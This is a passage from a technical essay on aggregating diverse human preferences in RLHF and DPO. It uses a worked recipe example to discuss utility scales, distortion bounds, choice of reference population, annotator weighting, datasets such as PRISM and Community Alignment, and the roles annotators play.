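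Someone who accepts every premise still has to choose the weights $a_i$. Doubling a person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until people's utilities share a unit. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which can't yield equal weights unless the scale of each utility is meaningful. The paper defines a utilitarian planner as one whose choice probabilities are a weighted average of everyone's. If each person is weighted equally, the planner's choice probabilities for the four dishes are the pooled win rates, and the stew wins.

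### The argument from what comparisons leave open

Shirali and colleagues derive the average in another way. They divide people into types, where everyone of a type has the same utilities. A rule $f$ combines the types' utilities for a response into one number. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to all of a type's utilities, so Shirali and colleagues require $f$ to rank the responses in the same order for every set of utilities that fits the data.

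Let the vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$ hold the types' utilities for two responses. If $f$ ranks the second response higher, it must still do so after we add the same vector $c$ to both, so only the difference $r_2-r_1$ can matter. Shirali and colleagues also assume that the responses are varied enough for utilities to take any value in a range, and that $f$ is reasonably smooth or monotone. Their Proposition 3.1 concludes that $f$ must be affine:

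$$f(r)=a_0+\sum_u a_u\,r_u.$$

Strictly, the requirement fixes only the ranking of responses, so the exponential of such a sum, which gives the same ranking, would also meet it.

The result excludes max-min. Max-min picks the salad from the original table of four dishes, but it picks the stew if we add 10 to every number in the vegetarians' column. That change raises every dish's average by 3, so B still has the highest average. Shirali and colleagues get from an affine rule to the plain average by adding that unequal weights need a strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might have one, such as wanting to give disadvantaged people more weight.

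The argument covers only rules that score a response from people's utilities for that response alone. It does not rule out the pooled fit's target, the Borda score, which also depends on the alternatives. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge this, and object to Borda because of that dependence.

### A common zero and a common unit

Proposition 3.1 assumes that each type's zero is unknown but its unit is known. The average depends just as much on the second assumption. Doubling every number in the vegetarians' column leaves their ranking of the dishes unchanged but gives D the highest average. If we instead rescale each group's numbers to run from 0 for its least favourite dish to 1 for its favourite, the stew has the highest average.

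| Treatment of the vegetarians' utilities | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As in the original table | 0.90 | **1.40** | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Doubled | −0.30 | 1.40 | 1.30 | **1.80** |
| Both groups rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | **0.70** | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The Bradley–Terry model settles the unit of utility only if everyone's choices are equally noisy. Under that assumption, if the vegetarians' utilities doubled, they would pick the salad over the optional-meat dish 88% of the time instead of 73%, and the change would be visible in the data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state the assumption openly in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, where one number, the same for every user, converts differences in utility into choice probabilities. Without it, vegetarians could care twice as much as the table indicates, be twice as noisy, and still make exactly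 the choices in the table.

The problem could easily arise among annotators. Suppose two annotators would benefit equally from the better of two answers, but one reads carefully and picks it 73% of the time, while the other is tired and picks it 62% of the time. Their utility differences on the Bradley–Terry scale are 1 and 0.5, so the tired annotator counts half as much toward the average.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) distinguishes two properties of aggregation rules. A rule is translation independent if adding a constant to anyone's utilities does not change the choice, and scale independent if multiplying anyone's utilities by a positive constant does not change it. Averaging utilities is translation independent but not scale independent. The reverse is true of multiplying together people's gains over a fixed starting point.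 A theorist who trusted the zero points of people's utility scales more than the units could therefore adapt the reasoning behind Proposition 3.1 to defend the product.

Defenders of rules such as max-min can also reply that a developer can supply the missing zero by choosing a baseline. Aouad and colleagues assume an "outside option" that everyone values at 0, and Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's gain over a coin toss. Comparisons identify differences, so they can identify gains over a baseline response if each person or type compares other responses with it. The unknown constants then cancel, which removes the objection to max-min. The reply seems right to me, but somebody must pick the baseline, and under these rules a different baseline can change the winner. Choosing a baseline also doesn't supply a common unit.

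### Why anonymous comparisons do not identify the average

Even if we put people's utilities on the same scale by assuming their choices are equally noisy, unlimited comparisons don't identify average utility if the data don't record who made each choice.

In the recipe example, 70% of people prefer the stew by 1 and 30% prefer the optional-meat dish by 4, so the optional-meat dish has the higher average utility, by 0.5. In a second population, everyone prefers the stew by 0.07, so the stew has the higher average utility. The stew wins 51.7% of comparisons in both cases, so nobody could distinguish the populations using anonymous comparisons between these two dishes, however many they collected.

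Comparisons with the other dishes would help here, because the pooled choices among all four do not fit any population in which everyone agrees. But adding more dishes does not solve the problem in general. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) constructs populations in which every comparison is an even split.

In a numerical example, one person in ten values one dish at 7 and every other dish at 0. The other nine value that dish at 0 and each of the others at 0.22. When that dish is compared with another, the minority nearly always picks it and the majority slightly favours the other, so choices split evenly overall. The dish has an average utility of 0.7, against 0.2 for each of the others. But every pair splits evenly whichever dish the minority favours, so the data cannot be used to identify it.

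Shirali and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to beat chance at recovering the average ranking for every population from a fixed number of anonymous comparisons. The result does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. If everyone's utilities are multiplied by 100, and people who are indifferent to everything are added until the original members make up 1% of the population, the average utilities stay the same but nearly all comparisons become coin tosses. Larger multipliers, with proportionally more indifferent people, bring the data arbitrarily close to pure coin tosses, whatever the original ranking was.

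### What a second label adds

Suppose each annotator compares the stew and the optional-meat dish twice, and the two answers are independent. In the recipe population, 37% of annotators pick the stew both times, compared with 27% in the population where everyone slightly prefers the stew. We can therefore learn how much people differ by asking each person twice.

Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. They need pairs of labels from the same person, though not on the same question, and from these they train a model to predict joint answers. With it they estimate how much people's utility differences $\Delta_i$ vary around their mean $\bar\Delta$, and put the variance into an approximation of the pooled win rate:

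$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(\Delta_i)\big]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i).$$

Standard DPO in effect keeps only the first term. In a small simulation with three types of people, DPO favoured responses in the middle, while average utility was highest on either side. The corrected version moved to the sides, more clearly when the correction was made stronger than the theory suggests. The correction is still an approximation, and it can still rank the stew first when groups are as far apart as the meat-eaters and vegetarians.

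Richer data allow an exact method. Suppose one person of each type labels every pair, the types are equally common, and we keep only the pairs on which all of them agree. The chance that everyone picks the first response is the product of the terms $\sigma(\Delta_u)$, and the chance that everyone picks the second is the product of the terms $\sigma(-\Delta_u)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each ratio $\sigma(\Delta_u)/\sigma(-\Delta_u)$ equals $e^{\Delta_u}$, so

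$$\frac{P(\text{all pick the first})}{P(\text{all pick the second})}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big).$$

The exponent is the number of types times the average utility difference. Fitting DPO to the unanimous pairs, with the scale adjusted to match, is therefore consistent, meaning that the estimated policy converges to the right one as the data grow.

The drawback of using only unanimous panels is that it discards a lot of data. In the recipe example, if each panel has seven meat-eaters and three vegetarians, unanimous panels choose the optional-meat dish 148 times as often as the stew, which is the correct preference. But only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous.

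Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference models must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to use all the data must therefore give up either consistency or direct training of the policy. A developer who gives up direct training can fit a reward model for each type, average their scores, use the averages to relabel the data, and run DPO on the result, but this requires training and storing several models.

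In a test with Llama-3-8B, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with average utility by 4.3 percentage points, to 93.9% for reward models and 71.7% for DPO. These gains don't account for the number of labels collected, because the researchers resampled the three simulated types on each pair until all three agreed.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the data anonymous and instead assume that people's utilities are symmetric around the average, meaning that any deviation from it is as common as an equal deviation in the opposite direction.

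Under this assumption, a response wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when it has the higher average utility. If two responses have the same average, the people who lean toward one balance those who lean toward the other, and the pooled win rate is exactly 50%. Raising one response's average from there while keeping the spread the same raises its win rate above 50%.

The sign estimator fits scores that rank as many pairs as possible the way people did, regardless of how large the score differences are. The usual likelihood depends on the size of those differences, and this causes the pooled fit's error even in a symmetric population. Engineers can use the sign estimator by replacing the loss function, without tracking annotators.

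When utilities are linear in a set of features, the estimator recovers the direction of the average utility vector but not its length. Its error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Aouad and colleagues compare this with $n^{-1/d}$ for the best earlier estimators of similar generality, where $d$ is the number of features. With 100 features, halving the error at that rate would take $2^{100}$ times as much data.

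The estimator was also tested on simulated personas calibrated to real users, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average utility vectors fell from 63 degrees with the standard fit to 41 degrees, and the rate of disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. An angle of 41 degrees is still a large error, and simulated people may differ from real ones in more regular ways than real people differ from each other.

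The recipe example breaks the symmetry assumption. The stew's utility minus that of the optional-meat dish averages −0.5. The difference is 1.5 above this average for meat-eaters, who make up 70% of people, and 3.5 below it for vegetarians, who make up 30%. The stew still wins just over half of the comparisons between the two, so the sign estimator ranks it higher. The stew also beats the other two dishes, so the estimator ranks it first overall. Without symmetry, the sign estimator follows pairwise majorities, and this is most serious when a small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

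### How much average utility a method can lose

Even if no method can always achieve the best average utility, we can measure how far below it a method might fall. Gölz and colleagues use distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, a population gets half the average utility it could have had.

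They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x)-u(y)))$, with the same $s$ for everyone. (They call $s$ $\beta$, which here already stands for the penalty's weight.) On the scale of the recipe table, $s$ is 7, the largest utility difference anyone can have, which is between the vegetarians' values for D and A.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

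$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many responses. The bound is 1.08 at $s=1$ and 3.5 at $s=7$, and for large $s$ it is about $s/2$. The population in which a tenth of people love one dish explains why. A method that can't tell which dish is special will usually serve one of the others, and deliver 0.2 instead of 0.7.

The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because the noise in their choices carries the information about how strongly they prefer one response to another. If someone picks the better response every time, their choices don't show how much better it is.

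Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. Without fitting scores to responses, it looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat on average if people compared their responses. Such a policy is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and score their own chance of winning minus their opponent's. In voting theory, this strategy is known as a maximal lottery. If three equal camps hold the firm rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. In the recipe example, the stew beats every other dish head to head, so Nash learning always chooses the stew.

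The guarantee follows from bounding the logistic curve with straight lines. If someone values one response by $d$ more than another, their probability of choosing it exceeds their probability of choosing the other by $2\sigma(sd)-1$. For $d$ between 0 and 1, this curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $s/2$, and above the straight line joining its endpoints, which has slope $2\sigma(s)-1$. Averaging a linear function of utility across people gives a result that depends only on their average utility. No allowed policy beats the Nash policy head to head, including the one with the highest average utility, so the Nash policy's average utility can be lower by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the two slopes, which is the bound above. The bound holds however engineers sample the pairs and however tightly they limit the policy's distance from the reference model.

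RLHF has weaker guarantees. With no limit on distance from the reference model, its distortion is at most the square of the Nash bound, so at most about 12 at $s=7$, and for large $s$ it is at least about $s$. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, relies on the same kind of pooled fit. In the worst case, its top model could give users only about $1/s$ of the average utility that another model on the list would.

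When the policy's distance from the reference model is limited, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $s$. The example behind this result has three responses. Suppose $s=10$ and nearly everyone values $a$ at 0.1, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, but one person in 5,000 values $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all comparisons include $c$. Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to it, but $b$ wins slightly more often because a few people prefer it, so $b$ scores higher than $a$ in the pooled fit. If the reference model almost never produces $c$, and the limit keeps the policy from changing that, the choice is effectively between $a$ and $b$. RLHF selects $b$, although the average utility of $a$ is 500 times higher.

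This requires $c$ to appear more than 20,000 times as often as $a$ in the comparisons but hardly ever in the reference model's output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this severe mismatch causes the exponential growth. The paper analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, where fitted scores cannot exceed set limits, and finds that distortion grows only in proportion to $s$ when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. That is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. I think this answers the most alarming result about RLHF for developers who compare fresh samples from the model they are about to train, but not for those who reuse old comparisons of other models' answers.

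Ranking options by average utility requires only a unit of utility, but distortion is a ratio, so it also requires a zero point. If we set the utility of each group's least favourite dish to 0, as the model's assumptions allow, the optional-meat dish averages 2.6 and the stew 2.1. The distortion from serving the stew is then 2.6/2.1, or about 1.24, far below the worst case of 3.5.

Results from human ratings are in the same range. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured utility with held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. It fell to 1.08 when the policy could serve different coffees to different groups.

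## Whose judgments count, and what they measure

All four targets depend on a choice of population. A subgroup is part of a population, and an average, Pareto efficiency and a fairness floor are each defined only for a stated set of people. The recipe example has so far used the assistant's current users, 70% of whom eat meat, and weighted them equally, but neither choice follows from the comparison data.

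Let $w$ be the meat-eaters' share of the total weight. The average utility is $7w-4$ for the stew (A), $2w$ for the optional-meat dish (B), 1 for the salad (C) and $3-3w$ for the rich vegetarian dish (D). The optional-meat dish has the highest average only when $w$ is between 60% and 80%. Above 80%, the stew does, and below 60%, the rich vegetarian dish does.

### Annotators, users, everyone affected, the public

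Suppose that 90% of the annotators and 95% of the national public eat meat. Only 55% of the people served the dinners eat meat, because the vegetarians cook for larger groups.

| Reference population | Meat-eaters' weight | Dish with the highest average |
|---|---:|---|
| Annotators | 90% | A (2.30) |
| Current users | 70% | B (1.40) |
| Everyone who eats the dinner | 55% | D (1.35) |
| National public | 95% | A (2.65) |

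RLHF targets annotators' preferences by default, because the data contain only their choices. But annotators are whoever took the job, so there is little reason to treat their preferences as the target in their own right.

A company most obviously owes good answers to its current users, but its product also affects who remains a user. If the assistant serves everybody stew and half of the vegetarians stop using it, meat-eaters make up 82% of the remaining users. Stew then has the highest average score among current users, so a developer who checks that average will find nothing wrong.

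Counting everyone affected includes the dinner guests and the person who receives a letter an assistant drafted, but nobody keeps a list of such people. A national or world public is easier to define and has political appeal, but it gives weight to many people who never use the assistant.

Researchers who agree on a region must still decide whether to weight its countries equally or by population. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of language models that imitate survey respondents, used equal-sized samples from European countries. The researchers decided against weighting by population size because it would have made their estimand a quantity about Europe's population. As a result, a person in a small country counts for more than a person in a large one.

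Some populations also lack a census. To get results for Americans who use AI assistants, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) first had to estimate the age and education of that population from published adoption rates and census data.

### Weighting people or labels

Standard RLHF maximises a log-likelihood summed over comparisons, so a person who labels 1,000 pairs counts ten times as much as a person who labels 100, unless engineers correct for this.

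Suppose the annotators match the users, with seven meat-eaters to every three vegetarians, but each meat-eater labels 100 pairs and each vegetarian labels 50. Meat-eaters then supply 82% of the labels. The stew has the highest average utility if engineers weight the two groups by number of labels, but the optional-meat dish does if they weight them by number of people. To weight by people, engineers can divide each label's weight by the number of labels its annotator supplied.

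Giving annotators equal weight requires knowing who supplied each label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares several public datasets, including a well-known one that Anthropic released in 2022. That dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each, but it does not show which annotator made each comparison, so anyone who trains on it cannot weight the annotators equally.

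### Correcting a skewed pool

Post-stratification is the standard way survey researchers correct a sample that does not match its population. They divide the sample into groups and weight each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 annotators, 90% of them meat-eaters, and wants the average for the 70–30 user population. Each meat-eater gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each vegetarian gets 0.3/0.1, or 3. The unweighted averages are 2.3 for the stew and 1.8 for the optional-meat dish. Weighting returns them to 0.9 and 1.4, so the optional-meat dish has the higher average.

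*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies the same idea to annotators by copying labels in proportion to these weights. Here, each vegetarian's labels would appear about four times as often as each meat-eater's.

The correction reduces precision somewhat, because the result now depends heavily on 100 vegetarians. The 1,000 weighted annotators give an estimate about as precise as 690 equally weighted ones would. This effective sample size is usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. If the pool contained only five vegetarians, each would have a weight of 60, and one careless annotator could change the result. If it contained none, weighting could not correct for their absence.

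Weighting also assumes that the vegetarians in the pool resemble the vegetarians outside it. Suppose vegetarians who take annotation work value the stew at −2 instead of −4. The reweighted average for the stew is then 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5, which beats the optional-meat dish, although the pool now has the right share of vegetarians. Hiring more annotators in the same way would not help. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, list several errors that do not shrink as a sample grows. Recruitment may miss part of the population, some people refuse to take part, and those who take part may favour the first or last option they see.

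Reweighting also does not change how a method summarises preferences. If the developer applies these weights to a pooled fit, the win rates return to those of the 70–30 population, where the stew has the highest Borda score.

### PRISM and the choice of who decides

Two public datasets record enough about their annotators for researchers to study these choices. For the older one, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through a crowdwork platform in late 2023. They matched the UK and US samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. They also ran 33 studies in other countries, with quotas meant to represent world regions about equally. Participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated.

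Each participant filled in a survey and was then asked to hold six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. They wrote their own opening prompts, saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because most people held the same number of conversations, weighting by person and weighting by label should give similar results.

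In the survey, most participants agreed that an assistant should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed about how much value alignment matters, with answers spread widely around 54 out of 100. People who asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, also rated responses differently.

The ranking of the 21 models in the study depended on where people lived. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this movement could be due to chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people were also noisy.

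Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when some people choose a model for others. They repeatedly drew a sample of participants, found the model the sample rated highest, and checked how a wider population had rated it. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model with a lower average rating. Sampling only one group tended to harm people outside it.

In the American data, samples of 100 white people tended to pick models with higher average ratings across the whole population than representative samples of 100 did, but non-white people were worse off. This is probably because a more uniform sample identifies the majority's favourite more reliably, and the majority dominates the average. A representative panel is therefore not always the most accurate way to estimate a population average. Someone who still insists on one may have a different target in mind, or may think that people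 have a right to take part.

Representative panels can also be small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selected panels from PRISM to match American adults on seven attributes, including religion, education and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so a group making up 30% of adults had to fill 27% to 33% of the seats. The largest panel that met every quota had 145 members. Not all of them were American, because some had joined PRISM from other countries.

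### Community Alignment and the range of responses

Even the right people can't express a preference for a response they are never shown. In the recipe example, if the reference model proposes only the stew, the optional-meat dish and the salad, the developer can't learn from comparisons that vegetarians value the rich vegetarian dish at 3. A developer who wants the best average for everyone at the table would miss that dish.

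Zhang and colleagues tested for this problem by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had written or edited three of the responses to express different values. For example, one response to someone struggling with a loss might point to the support of that person's faith, while another might say that healing takes time. The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression.

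Within every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. Some of that variation would appear even if people chose at random, because each person's position averages only a few choices. The responses of 21 language models varied far less. In English, nearly all of them fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and they matched only 41% of people's positions.

Sampling more responses from a model did little to widen the range. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses to the same prompt included a traditional response, and 30% included one that stressed security. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%.

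They then tested whether this mattered for training, using an AI judge that picked the response that better fitted a given value. On PRISM's original responses, standard methods learned almost nothing about any of the four values. After fine-tuning on the more varied responses, models beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time, according to the same judge. The responses PRISM's participants saw were too similar to reveal some of their differences, even though the participants were unusually diverse.

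For the resulting dataset, Community Alignment, a separate set of 3,603 annotators from the same five countries, hired through a data-labelling platform, made 233,319 comparisons. Two thirds of these were in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 shared prompts. Researchers can use the shared prompts to tell whether two people disagree or just answered different questions.

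### Spending a limited labelling budget

Developers can save money by using a language model to predict what each person would choose and paying people to label only some of the pairs. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so the developer has to decide whose predicted choices to replace with human labels.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat this as a welfare problem. They choose the set $S$ of pairs for people to label, within a fixed budget, to maximise

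$$J(S)=\sum_i w_i\,h\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big).$$

Here $U_i(S)$ is 1 minus the average squared error in person $i$'s labels, treating human labels as error-free. The developer sets the weights $w_i$ and the parameter $\rho \le 1$, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed positive constant. The function $h$ raises its input to the power $\rho$ and divides by $\rho$, or takes the logarithm if $\rho$ is zero. With $\rho=1$ the objective is a weighted mean. Lower values of $\rho$ give more priority to people whose labels are least accurate. Ding and colleagues call $U_i$ a utility, but it measures how accurately the training data record a person's preferences, not how much the person values the model's responses.

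They prove that maximising the unweighted mean can leave one group badly served even when the budget could have met every group's needs. For example, suppose two people have ten pairs each and the budget covers ten labels. The average squared error of the AI's guesses is 0.2 for the first person and 0.3 for the second. The first needs perfectly accurate labels, and the second would accept an accuracy of 0.7. Labelling all of the first person's pairs satisfies both. But each label removes more error when it goes to the second person, so maximising the mean uses all ten labels on the second person and leaves the first at 0.8. In the general result, the first group's accuracy can be arbitrarily low.

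Ding and colleagues also prove that if the budget can meet every group's requirement, then for some set of weights, an allocation that meets them all is optimal under the weighted mean. In the small case, any weight above 60% for the first person works. A developer would still have to decide what each group requires.

In their training experiments, Ding and colleagues used personas with synthetic preferences rather than human labels. They gave the personas' true labels to 20% of the pairs, with double weight for a designated tenth of the personas. The trained models recovered 75–86% of the improvement in average prediction accuracy that a full set of true labels would have brought compared with AI guesses alone. An earlier method that ignored these priorities recovered 50–59%. The method can therefore find errors in simulated preferences, but real people may be harder to predict.

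The priorities also affected the trained models much less than the data. Doubling the designated group's weight in the plain weighted mean raised the accuracy of its labels by 9 to 10 percentage points. But in the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the settings and then trained models, each measure of accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points for personas seen in training.

### When a label does not record a preference

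So far, we have treated a label as a measure of a preference, perhaps a noisy one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

In PRISM, some participants rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

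Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings of similar prompts by the same person as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. By that standard, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The cut-off is about one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores, so if the shifts were just noise, normally distributed around zero, about 32% of pairs would still exceed it.

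The PRISM figure also depends on whether one counts pairs or participants. The median participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which suggests that a few consistent raters supplied a large share of the pairs.

People can have a preference and still answer inconsistently. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a utility difference of 1 who answers the same comparison twice contradicts themselves 39% of the time. Their choices still show what they prefer on average. Random answers matter more when they are common in one group and rare in another.

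Suppose half of the meat-eaters in the recipe example label at random. Their labels look like those of people who value all four dishes equally. The remaining meat-eaters have 35% of the total weight and the vegetarians 30%, so the rich vegetarian dish has the highest average. That is the correct answer if the random labellers don't mind what they eat, but the wrong one if they do mind and didn't read the responses, and the labels alone don't show which is true.

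In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful.

This does not show that the filtered labels are better. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the pattern. Filtering also changes the reference population, in this case to one with a stricter view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

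Consistent answers can also mislead, because people may interpret the same question differently. When asked which response is more helpful, one person may always choose the more informative one and another the more comforting one. Both would pass a consistency check. A developer who gave each of them a personalised model would be mistaking a vague instruction for a difference in values.

### When several responses are acceptable

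A comparison also forces people to choose one response even when they might accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge each response separately as acceptable or not. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so both years can be reasonable answers.

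Three participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants. Chua and colleagues call the extra responses a hidden consensus, because a method that keeps only the most accepted response discards them.

The 79% does not show that the responses represent distinct Malaysian points of view. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each had accepted each response independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The figure therefore follows from lenient judges and a low threshold. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct views. Chua and colleagues do not claim to estimate national opinion.

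Their question nevertheless measures acceptability, which is a different variable from preference. Suppose people accept any dish with a utility of at least 0. Everyone then accepts the optional-meat dish, the salad and the rich vegetarian dish, while vegetarians reject the stew. Comparisons cannot reveal this, because they do not identify the zero point of anyone's utilities. A yes-or-no judgment does, although two people may set their thresholds at different levels of satisfaction. A developer could then allow any widely accepted response and choose among them at random or by some other rule.

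### What annotators are for

How to recruit annotators and handle disagreement among them depends on why their judgments matter. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators judge responses as the developers would if they had time. The developers are the reference population, so an annotator who disagrees with them has made a mistake. OpenAI described its 2022 InstructGPT project this way, saying that the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences. It selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. A representative pool of annotators would serve no purpose under extension, and average utility across users is relevant only if the developers want to maximise it.

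Some annotators provide evidence about facts the developer doesn't know. To find out whether a recipe's cooking temperature is safe, for example, the developer should ask people who know about food safety. The developer doesn't need to give meat-eaters and vegetarians particular weights, because the target is a fact, not a summary of preferences. Majority voting can work well here, since the majority of a large group of independent judges is very likely to be right if each judge is right more often than wrong.

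Evidence can also be about what a community thinks or wants. Such evidence best supports average utility and subgroup preferences as targets. It should come from a representative sample, or one that post-stratification can correct, and the data should preserve disagreement. Coyne argues that developers should record the percentage of people who hold each view, not just the majority's choice, and should not judge annotators by how often they agree with each other.

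On the authority view, annotators resemble a small legislature. Their decision gives developers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if the developers think the decision is wrong. Coyne bases this authority on random, representative selection of annotators and on the developers' consent to be bound. He leaves open how votes should be combined. Majority rule is a natural starting point, though a panel might also give extra weight to minorities.

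Giving annotators authority therefore gives the clearest support to fair procedures and fairness-constrained targets. Seven people in ten vote for the stew over the optional-meat dish, and a minority's strong feelings do not normally give it extra votes. A developer who treats annotators as evidence about welfare would call the stew's win an error, but one who has granted them authority may have to accept it, unless the panel's rules protect the vegetarians.

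Problems arise when a developer mixes incompatible roles. For example, it makes little sense to recruit a representative panel and then remove members who disagree with the company. Coyne also warns that a company could present its annotators as independent experts or representatives while still controlling the result, which would make the company appear less responsible for it than it is.

Developers have not always explained which role they intend annotators to play. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial or implicit reasons for how developers select annotators and combine their judgments. Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants comes closer to the evidence role than OpenAI's did. Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though it chose them partly for the sophistication of their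 conversations. Neither paper is a guide to how the companies recruit annotators in 2026.

Coyne recommends using different annotators for different qualities. Developers could set the assistant's tone, ask experts about medication doses, sample a community's views on what is offensive and give a representative panel authority over political controversies. Each quality would have its own reference population. A single response can involve several qualities, so someone must decide how much each counts. Coyne suggests asking whether that decision, too, belongs to the developers, to experts or to the public.

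## Subgroup preferences as targets

Rather than settle how much weight vegetarians deserve in a single average, a developer can give each group a target of its own. Suppose the reference population divides into groups. The average utility of a response $y$ within group $g$ is

$$\bar u_g(y)=\frac{\sum_{i\in g} w_i\,u_i(y)}{\sum_{i\in g} w_i}.$$

A subgroup target is the list of these averages, one per group, or a separate policy for each group that makes that group's average as high as possible. In the recipe example, the stew (A) scores 3 for meat-eaters and −4 for vegetarians, and the developer keeps these numbers separate instead of combining them into 0.9. The meat-eaters' target is the stew, and the vegetarians' target is the rich vegetarian dish (D). With separate policies, everyone gets a utility of 3, which no single policy can achieve because the highest average utility a single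 policy can reach is 1.4.

With separate targets, the developer also does not need to compare utilities across groups. D remains the vegetarians' favourite if the developer adds 10 to every number in their column or doubles them all, so the two groups' utilities need no common zero or unit.

### Recorded attributes, latent types and individuals

A developer can define groups by a recorded attribute, such as whether users ticked a box saying they are vegetarian, or infer latent types from people's choices. A type whose members consistently avoid the stew might include vegetarians, people who keep religious dietary rules and people who just dislike stew.

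Recorded attributes show whose preferences the developer is measuring, but people who share an attribute can still disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on how models can represent human disagreement, therefore recommends using attributes to define and audit a population without assuming that its members share one viewpoint.

Suppose the developer knows users' ages but not their diets. Under-30s make up 40% of users, and half of them eat meat. Five in six users aged 30 and over eat meat, so the overall share is still 70%.

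| Age group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 30 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.50** |
| 30 and over | **1.83** | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The younger group's target is the rich vegetarian dish, and the older group's is the stew. Serving each age group its own target gives an average utility of 1.7 across all users, which is more than 1.4 but far below 3. The older vegetarians, a tenth of all users, get the stew and a utility of −4. They would be better off under the single policy that serves everyone the optional-meat dish (B).

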